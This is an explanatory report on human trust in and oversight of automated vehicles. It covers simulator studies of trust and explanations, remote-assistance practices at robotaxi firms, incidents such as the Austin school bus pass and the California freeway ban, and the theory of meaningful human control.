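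Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Eight times per drive, Ebinger and colleagues had drivers rate aloud, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the system at that moment. In longer questionnaires, people answer whether the system is, for example, dependable or deceptive. Reliance is easier to observe. Eye trackers record how often drivers look at the road, and the car can log each time they brake, steer or switch the automation off. The editorial *Trust in Automated Vehicles* cites a survey in which drivers said they switched off partial automation more often when they distrusted it.

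None of these measures shows by itself whether trust is well calibrated, because a driver who never intervenes may be supervising a car that doesn't need intervention. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024), 49 people watched video from a car-mounted camera and could intervene whenever they sensed danger. The researchers counted it as over-trust when the software was driving worse than a human would and the viewer did not intervene.

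Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people complete three 15-minute motorway drives in a Level 3 simulator, with YouTube available on a tablet. One drive had heavy rain and slight swerves, and the researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well it went. On that drive, participants reported less trust, took over more often and watched the road more than in good weather.

On the last drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Reported trust fell immediately, then gradually recovered in full. Monitoring rose when the failure began and fell as soon as it ended. For a while, drivers said they trusted the car less but had already stopped watching it as closely, so their answers alone would have made them seem more cautious than they were.

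### How one ride changes trust

A simple formula shows how trust might change with experience:

T_new = T + a(outcome − T)

T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 for a good ride and 0 for a bad one, and *a* is the share of the gap between trust and outcome that one ride closes. Suppose T is 0.80, and *a* is 0.30 after a bad ride but only 0.05 after a good one. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) One bad ride lowers trust to 0.80 + 0.30 × (0 − 0.80) = 0.56. The next good ride raises it only to 0.582, and it takes 16 good rides in a row to get back to 0.80.

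It can be reasonable to give a bad ride more weight than a good one, because someone who expects good rides learns more from a failure than from another good ride. Ebinger and colleagues add that an unexpected failure contradicts the driver's understanding of the system, so the driver has to revise that understanding before trust can recover.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured the imbalance between trust lost and trust gained in a task outside driving. Seventy-five people took a memory test with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 questions, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, depending on the participant's own answers. Correct advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9 points, so it took about three pieces of correct advice to offset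 one error.

Part of this imbalance may be arithmetic, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. If T is 0.75 and *a* is 0.05 for both good and bad outcomes, the formula gives a loss of 3.75 points and a gain of 1.25 on a 100-point scale. When participants' own answers were right throughout, the measured loss was 3.7 points and the measured gain was 1.2. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses a model with separate weights for successes and failures, but whether a failure has the larger effect still depends on how high trust already is.

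Equal weights for successes and failures probably don't fully explain the results. They would eventually bring trust close to the aid's reliability, which was 70, 80 and 90 percent in the three groups, but after 40 questions trust averaged 57, 74 and 82. If participants treated the trust scale as a percentage, some extra weight on failures would explain the shortfall. The difference in weights would still be much smaller than the sixfold difference in the illustration.

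*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) presents a similar linear model, fitted to data from an online driving study. The model's coefficients vary with the incident, whether the car could handle it, and whether the person took over.

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) fitted an equation of the same form as the illustrative formula to each of 16 people in a Level 3 simulator. Every second, the model multiplies trust by a number close to 1 and adds a constant. It also adjusts trust, usually downwards, if the car is in a construction zone. Two similar equations track perceived risk and mental workload. The model predicts that the person will use the automation when trust or workload is high enough or perceived risk is low enough.

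The three equations fitted the data from 9 of the 16 participants to within 10% of the rating scale. The researchers then used the first half of each drive to predict the second half for seven well-fitted participants. All three predictions stayed within that margin for only one person, though the model predicted when four of them would use the automation with over 80% accuracy. The simulated car never made a mistake, so the model describes how trust responds to difficult surroundings, not to mistakes by the car.

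People's trust also varies too much for one set of numbers to fit everyone. Participants in the online Level 2 study behind *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) rated their trust at each intersection. Trust typically dropped sharply after an error and recovered gradually, but some people's trust stayed low throughout, even while the car drove reliably.

Applying any of this to ethical decisions is difficult because it isn't clear what counts as a good outcome. Yang and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced trust by 5.0 points when it led participants to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept their answer and got the question right. People partly forgave an error that did no damage. Similarly, a car that passes cyclists too closely may gain trust each time, because nearly every close pass ends without a collision. But a passenger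 who worries about the cyclist may consider it a bad ride, so the same trip could raise one person's trust and lower another's. None of these models includes the person's moral opinion of what the car did.

### The wish to ride after a fatal choice

In *Let the Driver off the Hook?*, Kuhn, Reit and colleagues (2024) asked 33 people, mostly young and all from a university, how a fatal decision would affect their wish to use an automated car. Participants first spent eight minutes in a simulated Level 5 car. Then at a computer, they imagined riding in such a car when a child with a football jumped into its lane.

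Participants saw still pictures of four endings in random order. The car swerved into an oncoming truck and killed the participant, swerved onto the pavement and killed an elderly person, carried on and killed the child, or stopped without harming anyone. After each ending, participants rated their feelings and their intention to use an automated car.

| Ending | Intention to use | Well-being | Disgust |
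|---|---|---|---|
| Participant dies | 3.17 | 2.31 | 2.26 |
| Elderly person dies | 3.39 | 2.75 | 2.52 |
| Child dies | 3.15 | 2.34 | 2.88 |
| Nobody is harmed | 4.97 | 4.62 | 1.11 |

Intention to use the car was much lower after any of the three deaths than after the harmless stop, but didn't differ significantly among the deaths. Kuhn and colleagues note that negative emotions were strongest when the child died and weakest when the participant died, but of the five emotions they list, only disgust differed significantly between those two endings.

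The physical measures added little. The researchers recorded EEG from 21 people and got usable data from 18. The balance of activity between the left and right sides of the forehead didn't differ significantly between endings (p = .27). A webcam filmed the other 12 people, but the software never detected any one emotion in more than two of them, which was too few to test. The researchers suspect that moving images would have produced stronger expressions.

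These results seem to conflict with the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, whose participants were far less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers. But those participants were considering how a car would be programmed, while Kuhn's saw a single crash and may have thought of it as an accident rather than a policy. Kuhn's experiment also had only 33 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference between the effects of the deaths.

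Kuhn and colleagues didn't ask participants what the car should do before showing them what it did, so the results can't show whether disagreeing with the car puts people off. Participants also didn't have to supervise the car afterwards. Ebinger and colleagues mention an experiment that came closer, a desk-based driving game in which some obstacles involved ethical decisions. Players took manual control more often in the more extreme situations.

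### Explanations, right and wrong

A car can say what it is doing, why, or both. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reviews research on when it should. Drivers prefer to hear an explanation just before the car acts rather than afterwards, and passengers want explanations in risky situations but not all the time. Constant explanations can overload a supervising driver and distract them from the road.

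Explanations can also be wrong. In the online study *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people videos of a simulated car dealing with situations such as a pedestrian stepping out or a cyclist ahead. Each person saw nine situations three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, it might correctly say so, say it was braking for a cyclist, or say it was merging right because of a cyclist.

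| Average response | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of the driving, even though the driving was always the same. Confidence fell about another half point when the car described an action that would have caused a crash. People saw each situation three times, which probably made the errors stand out, so a single wrong explanation on a real journey might have a smaller effect.

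The lower confidence in the car's driving may be sensible, although Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might brake correctly this time and misjudge the next pedestrian's path. An error may be a sign of faulty perception if the driving software produced the explanation, but if a separate program did, the car may have perceived the scene correctly.

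Atakishiyev and colleagues tested a separate AI model that answers questions about images. Across five traffic scenes, it seemed to explain the car's actions correctly when the questions were straightforward, but it gave false explanations when they were misleading. If a passenger asks why the car is turning left when it is turning right, its answer should correct the mistake.

Kaufman's participants only rated videos. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023), 30 people took over from a simulated Level 3 car when a small onboard robot asked them to. For half of them, everything the robot said was accurate, but for the other half, one in three of its statements about an event was wrong. On the first drive, the robot gave its reasons straight away, and on the second, only if the driver asked.

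When the robot volunteered its reasons, drivers obeyed the accurate and inaccurate versions about equally often. When drivers had to ask for the reasons, they obeyed the inaccurate version less (p = .035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that the explanations encouraged drivers to trust an unreliable robot too much. But drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests in the experiment, so this comparison depends on very few refusals. The order of the two drives was also fixed.

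Treating obedience as over-trust has another problem. The robot's descriptions of events were unreliable, but the construction work or fog that prompted the takeover was real, so a driver who complied despite a wrong detail was doing what a fallback user is supposed to do.

Drivers' response times are more informative. They averaged 2.45 seconds with the inaccurate robot and 1.54 seconds with the accurate one, perhaps because drivers with the inaccurate robot were checking the road for themselves. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour, as in Ebinger's experiment.

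### Wanting a way to step in

Many people who trust a car still want to be able to overrule it. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine sitting in an automated car in two situations. In one, another car cuts in on a busy motorway. In the other, their car slows to 20 km/h on an empty street before a school comes into view. Half the participants saw a simple display with a map and the speed, and the other half saw everything the car was processing and its recommended action.

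Participants reported their trust and chose what they would do, from nothing to taking over. The researchers converted these choices into the level of automation each person would accept. *Information vs situation* (2025), which gives the fuller analysis, found that the detailed display raised trust and comfort slightly in some scenes compared with the simple one. It raised the accepted level of automation in only one of six scenes, where the car slowed for no visible reason. In that scene, a randomly chosen person with the detailed display had only about a 60% chance of accepting more automation than someone with the simple display, counting ties as half.

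Tanevska and colleagues also found that people who reported more trust in the first situation tended to report more in the second (r = .58), but the levels of automation they accepted in the two situations were uncorrelated (r = −.002). They conclude that trust is fairly stable but that the autonomy people will grant depends heavily on the situation. The situation probably does matter, but the correlation exaggerates how much. Half the participants started on the motorway and half on the quiet street, so combining the two groups could hide a consistent personal preference.

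Fourteen participants added comments, and several wanted to keep the option of taking over even though they had no complaint about the car. One wrote that the car was doing what it should but they "would be happier that I can take over if necessary". Others worried about the drivers around them.

Level 5 designs often leave out controls. In the master's thesis *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti had 36 people ride in a Level 5 car in virtual reality, with optional buttons for informing the car or intervening. People who liked the buttons trusted the car significantly more than the others did. They also used the buttons less often, though that difference wasn't significant. However, Avgousti grouped participants by their opinion of the buttons after the ride, so liking the buttons may just be part of liking the car.

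The thesis treats interventions in a Level 5 car as mostly unnecessary, so it counts fewer button presses as an improvement. That makes sense if the car is always right. But when the car does something a passenger might object to, such as how it treats a cyclist, an unused button could mean that the passenger is content or that they have stopped paying attention.

### Whether explanations help people spot a bad decision

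Explanations can make people intervene less without making them better at judging when to intervene. In a made-up example, a driver supervises 100 manoeuvres, of which 10 are bad. Without explanations, the driver stops 6 of the 10 bad manoeuvres and 18 of the 90 good ones. With explanations, the driver trusts the car more and stops 4 of the bad ones and 8 of the good ones.

The ride is smoother and the driver is right more often overall, but the driver is no better at telling bad manoeuvres from good ones. A standard measure of this ability, d′ (d-prime), is the gap between the intervention rates for bad and good manoeuvres after each rate is converted to a position on a normal curve. It is about 1.1 with or without the explanations. The explanations have only made the driver more reluctant to step in, so two more bad manoeuvres go ahead.

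Testing for this requires a car that sometimes makes bad decisions, and most of these experiments didn't have one.

| Study | Rated trust or comfort | Behaviour measured | Tested whether people noticed bad driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | Yes | None, only a stated preference | No, the car always drove correctly |
| Tanevska and colleagues | Yes | None, only imagined actions | No |
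| Taylor and colleagues | Yes | Obeying requests, takeover time | No, only the robot's statements were wrong |
| Avgousti | Yes | Button presses | No |

Some evidence suggests that explanations help people drive. *Information vs situation* describes an earlier simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, in which the car explained its automatic braking. People drove most safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why, though they liked this combination less. They drove poorly when they heard only what the car was doing. However, driving well after a message about braking doesn't show that people would notice when the car shouldn't have braked.

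Telling drivers what the car can't do looks more promising. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people across two separate studies supervised a simulated Level 2 car on a city commute, five times each over about two weeks. In one study, the car sometimes reached a limit and gave the driver four seconds' warning to take over before it switched off. In both, it also failed without warning.

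Nkusi and colleagues report that the announced limits helped drivers calibrate their trust and intervene, and kept them watching the road. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so other differences between the groups might have contributed. Many drivers in both studies still responded dangerously late or badly to the silent failures, even though the car monitored their gaze and warned them when they looked away too long.

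The coloured boxes in Wang, He and colleagues' simulator worked in a similar way. Neither method would reveal a bad ethical decision, because a car can detect a cyclist, stay within its limits and still pass too close. An accurate announcement such as "Overtaking, cyclist ahead" would also leave out how much room the car plans to give, which the driver would need to know before the car pulls level with the cyclist.

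## Remote staff who supervise driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so the only person who might overrule it is a remote worker, who could be a thousand miles away and may have been looking at a different car a minute earlier. Companies had disclosed little about these workers until February 2026, when US senator Edward Markey sent questions to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, Motional, May Mobility and the truck company Aurora, and all seven replied.

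### How a car gets help

Six of the seven companies say that their remote workers advise the car and don't drive it. The car's software sends these workers a request when it encounters something it can't interpret or get past. Aurora (2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example. According to Waymo's letter, its software also sends requests when it could proceed confidently but might benefit from more context.

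Waymo matches the request with an available worker certified for that type of question. The worker hasn't been following the car, so they have to make sense of the scene from scratch. Zoox's workers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the software's planned actions. Motional's workers get data from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin.

Some requests need only a yes or no, while others need a path around an obstacle. Motional's cars propose a plan, which the worker can approve or replace. For example, the worker might substitute two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's workers can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, so they may face a decision similar to the one in the cyclist scene, where the car has to break a rule to make progress.

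The car's software makes the final decision on a remote worker's advice. It checks the advice against what the car's sensors detect and can reject or delay it. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to stop by itself. A Waymo worker's answer arrives within seconds on average, and the company says its software usually resolves the question before then.

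Tesla gives its workers more power. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its route or reboot its systems. As a last resort they can drive it remotely at up to 10 mph, but they can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla says this is rare and lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo has a tool that lets a worker prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to reach the shoulder of a fast road. In February 2026 the company said it had used this tool only in training.

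A Tesla worker can overrule a stranded car, whereas a Waymo worker mostly makes suggestions. But neither can decide to check on a car that is driving badly. Tesla's software assigns workers to cars that need help, and Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its workers don't continuously monitor any vehicle.

### Which decisions reach a person

A collision in Santa Monica shows why a remote worker can't help with a split-second decision. A student got out of a car in a queue of traffic near a school and crossed quickly between two waiting vehicles, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph in the other direction braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The federal crash investigator, the NTSB, says the remote worker called the emergency services after the collision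 and later directed the car to the kerb.

If the worker had been watching that car's video all along and had a brake pedal, the car would still have taken about 1.8 seconds to start braking. That assumes 1.5 seconds for the worker to react, plus the delay of 150 milliseconds each way that Waymo gives as typical for its US staff. At 17 mph, the car would cover about 14 m in that time, while its own software could stop it in about 4 m of hard braking. Waymo acknowledges that its requests to remote staff aren't designed for avoiding collisions, which it leaves to the software.

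A person would have had time to consider the earlier decision about how fast to pass a queue of cars near a school. But the software sends remote workers a request only when its confidence is low, so they miss most everyday conflicts as well as crash dilemmas.

Blocked lanes are the standard example of a decision that the car refers to a person. About 90% of Motional's requests in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but better software has cut this to about 6%. Workers also deal with construction zones, emergency scenes and school buses. Some of these cases involve ethical decisions in the sense used here, because moving off saves the passenger time but puts someone else at risk.

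If someone deliberately stands in front of the car, driving around them may be dangerous, but waiting may leave a frightened passenger stuck. None of the seven companies explained in its letter how workers should handle this.

### How many cars each worker covers

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Half of its remote workforce was in the Philippines and half in the United States. The company has grown since then. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a recall of 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive on freeways. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that by November the company was providing more than half a million rides a week, up from 400,000. No newer staffing figure seems to be public. If 70 workers were still on duty, each would cover at least 55 cars.

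Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* takes the February ratio as support for Waymo's claim that the software is in control nearly all the time. The ratio rules out one person secretly driving each car, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the cars need advice, because each request is short. With 70 people on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of staff time a week. If each request took 30 seconds (an assumed figure), the staff could handle about 1.4 million requests a week, more than three for every paid trip Waymo was making in February.

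The ratio of cars to staff matters most when many cars need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, a surge of requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff and groups of cars sat motionless at junctions, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. If 1,000 cars requested help at the same moment and each request took 30 seconds, 70 workers would need about seven minutes to handle them all, and by then some of the first cars might need help again at another dead traffic light.

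China's regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. That ratio would be expensive for a fleet of thousands, but one person could plausibly watch three cars and notice trouble before the software does.

### When help was wrong or late

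NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented mistake by a remote worker, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction while children were boarding. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to stop, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

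Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed before the worker replied "No". The Waymo then set off and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and investigators haven't yet determined why the worker gave the wrong answer.

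The car had stopped correctly by itself, and the human advice led it to break the law. All seven companies say their software would ignore unsafe advice, but here the software had requested help because it couldn't reliably interpret the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The safeguard is therefore likely to work well when sensors can detect a physical obstacle, such as a cyclist blocking the suggested path, but badly when the software needs help interpreting a scene.

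Remote advice may not explain the other school bus incidents. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that before Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another in Austin on 25 March 2026.

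Help can also come too late. In May 2026, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée entered a freeway construction zone near San Francisco and accelerated. Slade told CBS News that it sped along the closed lane for about 20 seconds at around 70 mph (*San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*). "No one was picking up," he said. A Waymo representative spoke to them only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over.

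This is a passenger's account, and it doesn't show whether the car had requested help. Twenty seconds might have been enough for a worker who was already watching to tell the car to stop, but it was probably too short for one who first had to answer a call and work out where the car was.

Stopping and waiting for help can also cause harm, because a stationary car that is safe for its own passengers may block an ambulance. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, describes firefighters arriving at an overturned vehicle with injured people inside and finding several driverless cars stopped nearby. California's April 2026 rules let emergency officials declare an area off limits, and driverless cars already inside must leave. The rules also set new standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize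 Trucks and Transit*.

These incidents became public because something went wrong, while the many occasions when a worker gave good advice presumably went unreported. The incidents therefore show how remote oversight can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### The closed freeways

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs at freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the recall report, Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

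Under the first explanation, the software traded one risk against another, and that trade-off put the car where people might be working. In both cases, the software might not have asked a remote worker for help, because it would have had high confidence either that leaving its lane was right or that there was no construction zone.

Waymo updated the software in June. It also made changes to allow "more Remote Assistance capability" once a car had entered a freeway construction zone. These changes might get a car out sooner, but workers on the road would already have been in danger.

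The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

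The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has also paused freeway rides in other states, though it still tests there with specialists behind the wheel. This in effect returns a supervising driver to the car on the roads where remote help was least useful.

Little is known about what remote staff did in either November incident. The published statements by the DMV and Waymo don't mention them. The cars on Route 101 may never have requested help, or they may have received bad advice, or good advice too late. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the highway patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the Interstate 280 incident. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* concludes that officers and remote operators didn't coordinate, but the car may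 still have contacted its own staff. Officers eventually stopped the car by steering a patrol car into its path.

### Safety records and missing numbers

Waymo's main defence is its safety record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

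This is strong evidence that the software and remote staff together cause fewer injuries than ordinary driving. It doesn't show how much the staff contribute or how good their advice is. Crash statistics also leave out illegal passes that endanger children without hitting anyone, as in the Austin incident.

Waymo says its remote staff must pass a test for each type of request, recertify every six months and lose their certification immediately if they make a mistake. In 2025 the auditing company TÜV SÜD reviewed the programme, spending several days at one of Waymo's centres, and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance.

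Critics mostly complain about what the companies keep private. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' answers, notes that none would disclose how often workers help the cars. Waymo argues that competitors could exploit the figure and that the raw number of requests means little because the software resolves most of them itself. The second argument is reasonable, but it is also a reason to publish more detail. The most useful figures for judging oversight would be how often workers' advice changes what the car does, how often the advice is wrong, and how often the software catches the error.

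Markey also asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss involving remote assistance. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla did not address the question. Aurora repeated that its workers only give advice, though the Austin incident shows that advice alone can cause a violation.

The senator's office objects that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with workers overseas, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Tesla, which employs only US staff, similarly argues that they know local road rules better. That knowledge probably does matter for a question about school buses, but hiring only in the United States wouldn't have prevented the error in Austin, because the worker who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan.

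The report also compares how long signals take to travel between car and worker.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Longest delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

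Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but it concedes that no research has established how much delay is safe when a worker only advises the car. If the car is stopped and the worker needs several seconds to answer, an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. The worker's response time is the bigger risk, because a child could step out while the worker is still looking at the scene, and only the car's own sensors would detect the child in time.

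Delay matters more for Tesla's remote driving, but Tesla gave no figure for it. At 10 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 8 m to stop. A total delay of 300 ms would add 1.3 m, which is a lot when a worker is moving a car out of a crowded junction.

### How responsible an overseer feels

A worker who can only approve the car's plan may not feel that the decision is theirs. Faas, Uth and colleagues tested this with a simulated delivery drone in *Don't blame me* (2026). They recruited 280 people online and analysed answers from 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a flight with a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. A sound signalled the problem, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

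A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, it left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, while the other three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. The researchers compared the groups by ranking everyone's answers (H = 98.87, p < .001). The number of options accounted for 36% of the variation in the ranks (H divided by one less than the number of participants), which is a large effect. People with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and knew less about the situation.

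The number of options did not significantly affect how responsible participants held the developer. The abstract reports the same for the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options (p < .02).

The one-option group made better and faster decisions, unsurprisingly, because their only option was the right one. They refused it only 22 times in about 700 decisions. Cutting the options from six to two brought no detectable improvement.

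In flights before the final crash, people with several options could choose badly and crash the drone, but people with one option could hardly go wrong unless they refused it or ran out of time. Some of the difference in how responsible the groups felt may therefore come from memories of earlier mistakes rather than the freedom to choose. Comparing only participants who had made no earlier errors would help separate the two.

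The volunteers' task resembles remote assistance in that an alert brings a person into an unfamiliar scene, with a few seconds to pick from a short list. But the volunteers watched videos with no real consequences, whereas remote assistants are trained, answer requests all day and could lose their certification over a mistake. Whatever their legal duties, remote assistants may also feel less responsible, even when they have a real choice, because they know the car can reject their advice.

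The Austin worker's situation was closest to the two-option group's, because "yes" and "no" would have led to different outcomes. If the result applies to remote staff, that worker would have felt responsible, while one who merely approves the car's only proposal might not. The result does not show which of them would be more careful. In the experiment, the people who felt least responsible made the best decisions, but only because the AI had already removed the wrong options.

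## Designing cars that answer to human reasons

Drivers supervising a car often have too little time to correct it, and remote workers hear only about the situations the software refers to them. Designers can instead try to build a car that takes account of what people care about before anyone has to step in. The main theory behind this approach, meaningful human control, requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that some person can properly answer for what the system does.

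### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arguments about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. Governments and campaigners adopted it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition they hoped engineers could use for cars as well as weapons.

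They argue that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process, but has neither the information nor the options to influence it much. Even a person with real influence may lack control if they can't respond properly in the circumstances or don't know what the machine can do. The drivers on the Gothenburg test track who saw the obstacle and expected the car to avoid it lacked control in this way.

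Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who continues on a clear road but would have stopped for a child is responsible for driving on. A driver having a seizure is not, because he would have driven on even if a child had been there. Human decisions can meet these conditions even if they result from ordinary cause and effect, so a machine can, in principle, carry out part of the process.

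This leads to two conditions for meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands it well enough, both technically and morally, to answer for what it does.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains tracking with the example of a thermometer. A thermometer tracks temperature, not humidity, because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature but doesn't move when only the humidity changes. Similarly, a car tracks a cyclist's safety if its driving changes whenever the cyclist's safety requires it.

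"Reasons" here means considerations that justify an action, which may differ from what the driver wants. Some are close to the manoeuvre, such as a driver's plan to overtake. Others are more distant, such as a legislator's aim of preventing head-on crashes. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked out the tracking condition for cars that switch between human and automated driving. In their model, the car responds to the closest reasons unless a more distant value overrides them.

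### One overtaking manoeuvre

In the cyclist scene from the first section, a passenger is in a hurry, the opposite lane is empty, and double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. We can test for tracking by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the car's plan changes when it should.

| Change to the scene | Should it affect the plan? |
|---|---|
| A van appears in the opposite lane | Yes, crossing the lines would now endanger several people |
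| The cyclist starts to wobble | Yes, the cyclist needs more room |
| The passenger's meeting is cancelled | Yes, there is less reason to overtake |
| The cyclist is riding an expensive bicycle | No |
| The yellow lines are slightly faded | No, the rule and its purpose are the same |

One good decision isn't enough to pass this test, because a car that stays behind the cyclist may be respecting the law or may be unable to overtake anything. The car also can't respond to the cancelled meeting unless the passenger has a way to tell it.

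Suppose the car crosses the lines because an engineer gave lost time a high weight. The tracing condition is met if the engineer knew this would make the car break the law behind slow cyclists and accepted responsibility for that. It isn't met if the engineer tuned the weight on empty motorways and never considered cyclists, unless someone else involved had the necessary understanding. The driver probably doesn't qualify, because someone can know how to brake without knowing when the car will cross a double line. If the car uses a neural network trained on human driving, it may be hard to find anyone who could have predicted the manoeuvre.

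A car can meet one condition and fail the other. Its manoeuvres might suit everyone even though nobody understands how it chooses them, or an engineer might know that it ignores cyclists' comfort.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can aim for. The first adapts the operational design domain, an engineering term for the set of conditions a driving feature is built to handle. They add a moral boundary to the technical one and illustrate the difference with a hammer, which can injure someone but ought to be used only on nails.

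| Property | In the cyclist scene |
|---|---|
| The designers define the morally acceptable situations for the system, and it stays within them | The manufacturer states whether the car may cross double lines, as well as whether it can |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the situation | The driver can tell that the car plans to pass, and the car can register that the driver would rather wait |
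| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Nobody holds the driver responsible for a gap that became visible only when the car was alongside |
| Clear links connect the system's actions to people who know they are responsible | Records connect the crossing to the people who permitted it, and those people know it is their decision |

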